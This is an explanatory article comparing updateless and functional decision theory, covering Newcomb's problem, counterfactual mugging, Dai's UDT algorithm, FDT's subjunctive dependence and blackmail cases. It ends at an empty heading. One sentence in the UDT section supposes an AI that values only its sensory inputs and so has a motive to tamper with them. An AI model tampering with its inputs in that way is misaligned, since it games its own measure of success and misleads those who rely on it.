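# Updateless decision theory and functional decision theory compared

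## Predictors, policies and the earlier theories

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are theories of rational choice, which pick out the option an agent ought to take given its beliefs, its preferences and the options open to it. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published FDT in 2017. Both theories deal with agents whose choices other people can predict or copy. They give such an agent the same basic advice, which is to choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that someone runs the procedure or works out its result. The theories are so close that people often treat them as one. But each comes in two versions, and the people who developed them disagree about how an agent should work out what would follow if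 its procedure gave an output that it does not give.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of this work starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor whose past predictions of such choices were 99% correct put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. She has since left, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

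Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Given one-boxing, box B is 99% likely to be full, so the average payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given two-boxing, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so the average payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist therefore takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the option chosen, and this dependence must be causal rather than merely evidential. The agent's choice cannot affect the prediction, so the probability that box B is full is the same number p whatever the agent chooses. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so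 the causal theorist takes both boxes. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates this by removing the back of box B, so that a friend standing behind it can see what is inside. Whatever the friend sees, the agent gains an extra $1,000 by taking both.

One-boxers reply that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Causal theorists accept this but deny that it matters. They say the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends two-boxing in this way even when both boxes are transparent, since taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Both sides calculate correctly, but they make different comparisons. The causal theorist compares two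 actions with the contents of the box held fixed, while the one-boxer compares people who choose differently, and the puzzle alone does not settle which comparison should guide a choice.

EDT wins the million in Newcomb's problem, but it does worse in a second kind of case. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers of the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. But chewing is also evidence of carrying the gene, so a plain evidential reasoner gives up the gum and becomes slightly more likely to die.

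Nozick had already challenged one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like this, where they refuse to act just to get good news. Yudkowsky's first answer is that a causal agent would bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the predictor looked, because the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same agent would have no reason to bind itself to avoid gum, since that would not affect the gene. The two cases therefore differ even under CDT, provided the choice is evaluated early enough.

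### Observations, policies and impossible suppositions

An *observation*, written x, is the information the agent has received when it must act. In a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, "box B is full" is an observation. An *action* is something the agent can then do, such as taking box B alone. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, such as "take box B alone if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty". With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies. In the original problem, the agent has only one possible observation, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

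In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call it "policy selection" when an agent compares whole policies, picks the best one, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the observation the agent has made. Under action selection, the agent compares only the possible responses to that observation.

*Conditioning* means restricting a probability distribution to the cases in which some statement is true. *Intervention* means setting a variable and recomputing only what it affects. The standard method for intervening, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses a graph with arrows from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows leading into the chosen variable, gives the variable a value, and follows the arrows leading out. EDT conditions on the agent's action, while CDT intervenes on it. The two operations can give very different results in Newcomb's problem.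 Suppose an onlooker thinks the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, and hence that box B is equally likely to be full or empty. If the onlooker conditions on "the agent takes one box", the probability that box B is full rises from 50% to 99%. If the onlooker intervenes on the agent's physical act, the probability stays at 50%, because no arrow leads from the act to the box.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from mathematics alone. For example, someone who has not multiplied 123 by 456 may be unsure whether the product is more than 56,000. A *counterpossible* is a conditional statement whose starting assumption is logically impossible, such as "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, this calculator would display 7337".

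An agent that knows its own program cannot avoid reasoning about counterpossibles. A deterministic program has exactly one output on a given input. Suppose a program returns "one box" when it receives a description of Newcomb's problem. This is a mathematical fact about the program, so the statement "on this input the program returns 'two boxes'" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. Yet if the program is to return "one box" because one-boxing is better, it must first assign some value to two-boxing, which requires working out what would happen if the false statement were true. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue for this reason that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents that are part of their environment needs an account of counterpossibles.

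Ordinary conditioning does not supply one. Once the agent has proved that it will not take an action, that action has probability zero, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent that starts out certain it will two-box will therefore do so, because it cannot evaluate the alternative. Adding a little randomness avoids the division by zero, but the difficulty remains. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost sure to take a bad action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. Conditional on the best action, the agent has been damaged and ought to pay for a reset, so that action can look bad for a reason unrelated to its effects.

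Logical uncertainty partly solves this problem. All but one of the options an agent considers involve a logically inconsistent world, but until the agent finishes deciding, it does not know which output its program will give, so it can consider each option without seeing a contradiction. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this point. However, logical uncertainty does not determine what else is true in each imagined world. If the program returned "two boxes", the predictor might have foreseen it or made one of her rare mistakes. The agent needs to know which before it can assign a sum of money to two-boxing, and it cannot work this out from the supposed output alone.

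### The road to functional decision theory

Several of the ideas in UDT and FDT appeared before 2009. The philosopher David Gauthier defended choosing by overall policy in 1994. Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2006 e-mail in which Dai set out what he later called a "proto-UDT". It also lists a 2007 blog post by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Joshua Von Korff's procedure, which one-boxes in Newcomb's problem without choosing acts merely because they would be good news in cases like the gum case. Most of the later work took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009.

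In March of that year Vladimir Nesov posted a problem there, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), that neither CDT nor EDT handles as its followers would have wanted beforehand. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. Omega adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid out $10,000, but only to an agent who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but after the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100.

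Yudkowsky had by then referred to a "timeless decision theory" of his own but had not written it up. Dai saw little hope that he would publish soon, and on 13 August 2009 posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which combined ideas from the forum with some of Dai's own. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm and consider what follows if that algorithm returns one output on its input instead of another. The algorithm never conditions on the input. The name "updateless" came later. In February 2010 Dai revised the rule because an agent that picks an action for each input separately can fail to coordinate with itself. The revised rule, UDT1.1, picks a whole policy, and the original has since been called UDT1 or UDT 1.0.

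Dai's first post prompted Yudkowsky to summarize timeless decision theory within a week, and the full paper followed in 2010. The name "functional decision theory" dates from 2017, when Soares and Ben Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* came out in March and a longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares in October. The longer paper lists Dai's post among several works that had explored similar ideas. Dai has not adopted the newer theory. According to a remark by Soares quoted on the LessWrong wiki's page *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai does not endorse FDT's emphasis on causal-style graphs and is holding out for an approach based on conditioning under logical uncertainty.

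### Timeless decision theory

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) illustrates the theory's central idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose someone knows the initial state of each machine but has not done the multiplication. On the usual reading of a causal graph, knowing all the causes should leave any remaining uncertainty about the two displays uncorrelated. Yet anyone who learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088 will conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky infers that the graph is incomplete and adds a node for the result of the computation itself, with arrows to both displays.

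An agent's decision gets the same treatment. The graph contains a node for the output of the agent's decision computation, and both the agent's own act and an accurate prediction of it hang from that node. The agent then intervenes on the node, where CDT would intervene on the physical act. In lightly tidied notation, it picks the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

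The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the value of each. The boxed arrow means "if the left side were so, the right side would follow", which the agent works out by surgery on the graph. In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" changes the prediction along with the act, so the agent takes one box. In the gum case, the gene influences which computation a person runs but not what a given computation outputs, and the output does not alter who carries the gene, so the agent chews. This gives a principled answer to Nozick's challenge, because a predictor's behaviour depends on the result of the agent's computation and a gene's presence does not.

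The formula's weakness is the term to the right of the vertical bar, "rest of universe", which stands for what the agent already knows about its situation, including what it has just observed. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has seen the coin land tails. Given tails, it cannot receive the $10,000, so paying yields −$100 and refusing yields zero. The agent therefore refuses, although before the toss it would have wanted a policy of paying. Yudkowsky conceded in the 2009 summary that the theory had open problems, and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them.

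UDT and FDT keep the idea that the agent chooses the output of a computation, but drop the step of conditioning on the observation. The agent still uses what it sees, but only to identify which output it has to produce. The rule in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper compares actions (FDT-action), though they say in a footnote that they prefer to compare policies (FDT-policy). Each of Dai's two rules therefore has an FDT counterpart that matches it on both points in the table, and any deeper disagreement must come from how each theory evaluates an output that the program does not actually give.

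| Version | First published | What it compares | Does it update on the observation before scoring the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless decision theory | 2009 (summary), 2010 (paper) | Actions | Yes |
| UDT1 | 2009 | Actions | No |
| UDT1.1 | 2010 | Policies | No |
| FDT-action | 2017 | Actions | No |
| FDT-policy | 2017 (footnote) | Policies | No |

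## Updateless decision theory: how it chooses and the case for it

### The 2009 algorithm

Dai starts with abstract computations and brings in the physical world afterwards to evaluate an output that a program does not actually give. The agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is a program with source code S. It can read S, and it receives a bit string X that records all its memories and sensory data. From these it must produce an output string Y, which is its decision. Running S to find Y would not help, because Dai is asking what S should be.

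Suppose that, given input X, S returns Y rather than Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X then receives Y, and someone who knows the rest of that program can trace the effects through its later steps. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y. A program can also depend on S without calling it. It might contain another subroutine, S′, which is written differently but always gives the same output as S. Supposing that S returns Y then means supposing that S′ does too, and Dai counts whatever follows from that among the *logical consequences* of Y. The connection can also be looser, since S′ might return only the first bit of S's output or match S on only some inputs. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is a computational consequence of the choice if the predictor runs the agent's own code, and a logical consequence if she reliably gets the same answer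 from a program of her own.

Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with S running somewhere inside it. Nobody knows which program that is, so the designers give S a list of candidates, the *world-programs* P1, P2, P3 and so on. The *execution history* of a program (E1 for P1, E2 for P2) is a full record of what happens when it runs. A utility function U expresses how the designers want these programs to run by assigning a number to each combination of histories. If what they want in one world does not depend on what happens in another, they can split U into a probability for each world-program and a separate utility for its history.

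The agent also needs some way of judging how the programs would run if S gave a particular output. It usually cannot deduce this with certainty, so Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" which supplies probabilities. On receiving X, the agent takes each possible output Y in turn and supposes that S returns it. The subroutine then gives a probability, written P_Y, to every combination of histories, and the agent calculates

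Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

The sum runs over all combinations. The agent returns Y*, the output with the highest total. For simplicity, Dai describes a brute-force search, but he expects a real program to find Y* in a cleverer way.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the same quantity as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E stands for a whole sequence of histories, and M is the mathematical intuition. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world-programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y upon receiving X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to one. X enters the formula only as part of the supposition, not as evidence about which world the agent is in. McAllister adds that M need not have the complete source code of the world-programs, as long as it knows enough about them to produce the probabilities.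 (In Dai's 2010 revision, a whole policy takes the place of the pair X and Y.)

### Learning without updating

Dai argues that never updating on what it sees does not stop the agent from learning, because in ordinary cases it acts just as if it had updated. When it receives X, its list may include worlds in which S never receives X and nothing else depends on what S would do with X. These worlds add the same amount to the score of every output, so the agent can ignore them. A Bayesian agent would set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest, but scaling every score by the same positive factor does not change which output scores highest.

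Dai illustrates this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, an AI must give the probability that it will be red. The AI's score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so an answer of 50% always scores −1. The world-program takes a number that fixes the order of the draws, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Before each draw, the program calls S with the list of colours drawn so far. The AI aims to maximise its average score over all the orders.

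Take the input "red, red". S receives it only in orders that begin with two red balls, so all the other orders drop out of the comparison. Three of the eight remaining balls are red, so red comes next in three eighths of the orders that are left. If S answers p, its average score on this draw is

(3/8) × log p + (5/8) × log(1 − p)

which is highest when p = 3/8. That is also the probability a Bayesian would reach by updating on the two red balls. In general, the best answer is the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. In Dai's sample run the AI starts at 0.5, falls to 0.444 and 0.375 after two reds, climbs back to 0.5 after two whites, and reaches zero once all the reds have gone. Its total score is −7.98, compared with −10 for an AI that answered 50% every time.

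The weights on the 3,628,800 orders never change during the run. At the start, three red balls in a row had a probability of 3/36, and two reds followed by a white had a probability of 5/36. After two reds, the next prediction depends only on the ratio of three to five, which has not changed. Dai made this point more generally in a November 2009 post, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. An agent can use the joint probability of everything it has seen together with each possibility, instead of the conditional probability, and act in exactly the same way. Its beliefs would then only get weaker, and Dai wondered why human beliefs do not work like that.

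The urn is an easy case because the designer listed every order in advance and gave them sensible weights. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited in May 2026) describes UDT as working well in well-defined problems that had a high prior probability, but failing to learn "in some senses". Newer proposals let the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

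### Counterfactual mugging

Updating and not updating give different results when a world that the observation has ruled out still depends on what the agent does, as in counterfactual mugging. Dai's program for this problem in *Towards a New Decision Theory* reverses the sides of Nesov's coin, so Omega asks for the money on heads and pays the prize on tails. The AI starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the output is "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega_Predict, which works out what S would have returned on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100".

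If utility equals the final balance and the predictor is perfect, the AI compares these amounts:

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT agent therefore pays. An agent that updates on heads considers only the first column of balances, where refusing is better by $100, so it refuses no matter how accurate the predictor is.

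Dai does not require a perfect predictor, only one that is accurate "by a sufficiently large margin", and the program's numbers show how large. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S would pay, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S would refuse. Then

- paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a;
- refusing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b.

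Paying is better when a − b is more than 0.01. If Omega is right with probability q whichever way S would choose, then a = q and b = 1 − q, so paying is better when q is above 0.505. If q is 0.99, paying is worth $5,000 and refusing is worth $150.

The mathematical intuition subroutine produces both a and b, and to do so it must examine Omega_Predict and estimate how closely it follows S. If the subroutine treated the prediction as fixed, a and b would be equal and the agent would keep its $100. So an agent that refuses to update will pay only if it also judges that the prediction would have been different if its own output had been different.

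The natural objection is that the coin has already landed heads, so the agent is giving up $100 for nothing. cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, answers that a UDT agent does not notice which side of the coin it is on. The agent considers two universes whose weights never change, and adds up what its decision implies in each. This describes the calculation correctly, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about the universe they are in. Dai's program values a dollar on tails the same as a dollar on heads, even after the agent has seen heads. The same algorithm would refuse to pay if its utility function counted only the heads balance.

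### The case for the theory

One attraction of UDT is consistency over time. An updating agent that could rewrite its own code before Omega's toss would have a reason to make itself pay after heads, since it would otherwise refuse. A UDT agent gives the possible outcomes the same weights before and after the toss, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

Dai connected this to the foundations of Bayesian updating in the November 2009 post, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* summarises. The economist Paolo Ghirardato had set out axioms that hold exactly when an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating. Dai observed that counterfactual mugging violates one of these axioms, as does the problem of the absent-minded driver, who wants to take the second exit but cannot tell on reaching an exit which one it is. Dai took the violations as a reason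 to replace updating. A reader who finds the axioms more convincing than the advice to pay could instead conclude that updating should be kept.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats consistency as a mathematical question, examining when agents keep their properties over time, which it calls "tiling". Earlier research studied agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, and ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The paper instead sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of UDT.

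The theory also applies to games between copies of the same agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players run S with the same input X, the world-program calls S(X) twice and gets the same answer each time. So the agent compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and chooses to cooperate.

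Questions about copies first led Dai towards the theory. In a comment on *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012), he recalls writing in 1997, before he had any interest in AI, about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. The list begins with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a subject goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should think the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

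A UDT agent can choose without answering. Beauty has the same memories and sensations at each waking, so the heads program calls S(X) once and the tails program calls it twice. Suppose that at each waking she can pay p dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, buying is worth

0.5 × (−p) + 0.5 × 2(1 − p) = 1 − 1.5p

so she buys at any price below 2/3, just as someone would who thought heads had a probability of 1/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, buying is worth 0.5 − p, and she bets like someone who thinks the probability is 1/2. The disagreement about what she should believe has become a difference in what she wants. Dai later described this as a general feature of UDT, under which rival approaches to *anthropic reasoning* (reasoning from the fact that one is a particular observer) are really different preferences.

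The 2012 list also includes the problem of designing an AI that cares about the outside world and not just its sensory inputs. An AI that values only its inputs has a motive to tamper with them. Dai's utility function applies to the histories of world-programs, so false readings would not by themselves count as success. Another problem on the list is what decisions are. Before UDT, Dai had considered the idea that nobody can change the quantum wavefunction of the universe, and that deciding means choosing which branch of it one's consciousness will continue into. On the later view, the wavefunction itself depends on the decision, just as the result of any computation depends on its subroutines.

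### What Dai left open

In 2009, Dai pointed out two gaps in the algorithm. The first is the mathematical intuition subroutine. Dai says what it must produce but not how, because he regarded handling uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. The agent's own behaviour makes this harder. The wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an agent that has not finished deciding still knows something about what it will do, just as people know they are unlikely to walk into a wall, and its probabilities have to reflect this.

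The other gap is between what people want and the programs in the list. Someone has to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about how P1, P2 and the rest should run. If the translation is wrong, the AI will optimise the wrong thing, however good its reasoning. Dai made the task harder by suggesting that the list should by default cover all of mathematics, since nobody can rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. The AI would then have preferences about every such structure, and would try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it is able to reason about.

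Dai called maximising expected utility a "temporary placeholder", to be used until someone found the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty. In 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, this problem was still open.

### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute may have been wrong to present FDT, which he calls its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had said that this work turns one major open problem into many. In a follow-up comment he said this criticism was probably unfair, since he did not think he had objected when the institute sent him drafts. He wrote that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve anthropic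 reasoning, counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and cooperation with a psychological twin all at once. Nobody knew then that the remaining problems would stay open for so long.

One of those problems concerns *indexical* values, which refer to the person who holds them, such as wanting money for oneself. Dai's utility function takes in the histories of whole worlds and cannot mark one person in them as "me", so it excludes such values, although people seem to have them. This affects the argument from consistency, because after heads a selfish person may care about the $100 in their own wallet and not about a counterpart who would have been rich on tails. UDT avoids the conflict between that person's earlier and later wishes by assuming an agent who never has such a conflict. Dai has since said that he is unsure whether he would pay in counterfactual mugging himself, though he is more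 confident that people should build AIs that do.

Another doubt is whether humans can use the theory, since the algorithm requires an agent that has its own source code and humans do not have theirs. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asks why so many people on LessWrong are confident that a chooser should regard itself as an algorithm. Dai replies that this had seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its code S can take the consequences of an action to be whatever follows logically from "S outputs this action", but even a superintelligence could not know every detail of itself as a physical system. He adds that the difficulty with humans makes him somewhat suspicious of the whole approach. DiGiovanni thinks that "decision" may be a vague concept, and that people can ask what to expect given that their brain goes through the process they call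 deciding. On that view, algorithms are abstractions for describing physical processes.

Dai also worries about mixed populations. Suppose nearly everyone follows UDT, a few people follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. The UDT agents cooperate because each is probably facing another UDT agent. The CDT agents defect and do better, so they have good reason not to switch to UDT. One commenter saw no serious problem here, since being wrongly thought to be correlated with other people is always an advantage. Dai accepted that the case does not necessarily show that UDT is wrong, but asked how anyone can know that they are not in the CDT agent's position. He raised the case while answering questions that Nesov had asked thirteen years earlier, in 2010, about cousin_it's list of five open problems for the theory, at least four of which Dai judged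 to be still unsolved.

Another researcher argued in a comment on the 2023 post that progress on a different theory of learning had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT and for much of its advice, even if none of the early formal versions was correct. Dai was not persuaded, because in his experience an approach that seems close to solving a philosophical problem tends to run into new ones. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025), a list of problems he has tried to make clear to others, includes problems with UDT.

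## Functional decision theory: how it chooses and the case for it

Dai's rule relies on its mathematical intuition subroutine for the hardest step, while FDT uses a graph. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a short April 2017 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes FDT as the view that an agent should choose the output of its algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm.

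### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares start with two calculators that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one of them show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although a cosmic ray could have upset a circuit. The inference would be just as good if the calculators shared no history, for example if humans had built one and aliens on the far side of the universe had built the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. If the function's output were different, both systems would behave differently.

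The idea of subjunctive dependence comes from timeless decision theory, which illustrated it with calculators on Mars and Venus, but the functional decision theory paper says more about where it applies. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

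A good predictor and the agent are related like two calculators doing the same calculation. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, assume that such a predictor runs the agent's decision procedure or something close to it. The manuscript of the later journal version drops this assumption. A predictor might look up the answer in a reliable book, and the book's answer would still depend on the agent's procedure. However, an accurate prediction need not depend on that procedure. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor goes only by eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on what she decides.

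### The rule

The longer paper states the rule as its equation (4):

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here a is one of the available actions, V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value. The argmaxₐ picks the action that maximizes the expression to its right. P is the agent's probability distribution over both ordinary facts, such as what is in a box, and the outputs of mathematical functions. For example, one variable might stand for 6288 + 1048, and P should assign a high probability to its being 7336. The arrows in the graph G show what would change, for causal or logical reasons, if a given variable changed. The observation is x, and do( ) stands for Pearl's intervention.

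FDT(P, G, x) appears twice, with two meanings. On the left it is the action the agent takes. Inside do( ) it names the graph node that stands for the output of the agent's procedure on those inputs. The paper underlines the inner letters to mark the difference. The model therefore contains a variable whose name refers to the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless, because the agent can use the name without knowing the value. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

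The paper writes the causal rule in the same form:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. First, CDT intervenes on ACT, the agent's physical action, while FDT intervenes on the output of the procedure that produces the action. Second, if the agent sees y instead of x, CDT conditions on OBS = y, while FDT moves its intervention to the node FDT(P, G, y). Equation (4) matches Dai's UDT1 on this second point.

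FDT's advice therefore depends heavily on G, and the paper gives no method for working out G from evidence. The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that an agent unsure which graph is right can weight each graph's answer by that graph's probability. The agent still needs some candidate graphs before it can do this.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The FDT graph for Newcomb's problem keeps the layout used in timeless decision theory, with arrows from the agent's function to her act and to the prediction. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek describes the function's output as effectively a common cause of the decision and the prediction.

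Setting the node to "one box" makes the agent take one box and gives a 99% chance that box B is full. Setting it to "two boxes" lowers that chance to 1%. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box.

An agent who follows this reasoning becomes almost certain that she will take one box, and so 99% sure that box B is full. Her confidence does not make taking both boxes the better choice under FDT, because she evaluates that option by setting the node to "two boxes", and in the resulting scenario the box is probably empty. A causal theorist will object that taking both boxes is better whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the act while holding the agent's function fixed, which they liken to imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336.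 Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal theorists imagine this. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they can suppose that her decision function said so too, but they do not suppose that the contents of the box would have been different.

The smoking lesion problem tests whether FDT also treats mere correlations as if they depended on the choice. It has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer, while everyone else has a 1% chance. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth $1,000 to those who enjoy it, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. For EDT and CDT, the problem is equivalent to Newcomb's, so EDT refrains from smoking for the same reason it takes one box, and CDT smokes for the same reason it takes two. FDT needs a different graph for this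 problem, with no arrow from the agent's function to the cancer, because a tumour doesn't model the agent's decision as Newcomb's predictor does.

The calculation is a little awkward, because the lesion also affects what the agent wants. Someone with the lesion likes smoking, someone without it slightly dislikes it, and neither can tell which kind of person they are. The graph therefore contains two functions, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion determines which of them controls the act. Let p be the probability of having the lesion, and let q be the probability that the function for people without it would output "smoke". An agent with the smoker's preferences then compares

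- smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000);
- refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so she smokes. Her choice leaves p unchanged.

The paper nevertheless calls this problem "badly confused" and advises philosophers to drop it. The problem requires an agent who does not know her own desires. It is also unfair to EDT, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so there would be no correlation.

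They prefer a case called XOR blackmail, in which an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to ask for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. MIRI's *New paper*, the post announcing the longer paper, explains why an FDT agent refuses. If there are termites, she loses $1,000,000 whether her function outputs "pay" (in which case no letter comes) or "refuse". If there are none, she loses $1,000 if it outputs "pay" and nothing if it outputs "refuse". The termites do not depend on her function, so she refuses. The journal manuscript's formula also subtracts $1,000 for paying in the termite case, where she would never receive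 the letter, but she refuses under that formula too.

### Mechanical blackmail

CDT also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, so Yudkowsky and Soares use another blackmail problem to distinguish FDT from both CDT and EDT. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if published. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and will publish the information unless the agent pays her $1,000. Nothing else can stop it. She wants the money without the exposure, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay. CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program.

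An FDT agent who receives the letter intervenes on the node for her response to it, and the blackmailer's prediction depends on that node. If her response is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

Suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that she mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay, and assume that she always blackmails those who would pay. Then paying costs $1,000, and refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so the agent refuses when e is below 0.1% and pays when it is above. The paper's first example, an error rate of 0.09%, fits this because refusing then costs $900. In its second example, the agent pays at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. The intended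 figure was probably 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100.

Below the threshold, the agent refuses even when she has the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. She then loses $1,000,000 she could have saved by paying $1,000. Schwarz calls such advice "insane". In his version, paying $1 once would prevent the agent's ruin, and she is certain never to be in such a position again. It no longer matters that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because she has already been blackmailed.

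This objection applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because an FDT agent refuses to pay only if the blackmailer is accurate enough, and the accuracy required depends on the price. If ruin counts as a loss of $1,000,000 and the price is $1, she refuses only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. She pays if the blackmailer is less accurate. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict on the remaining cases from neutral premises.

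### Precommitment, information and utility

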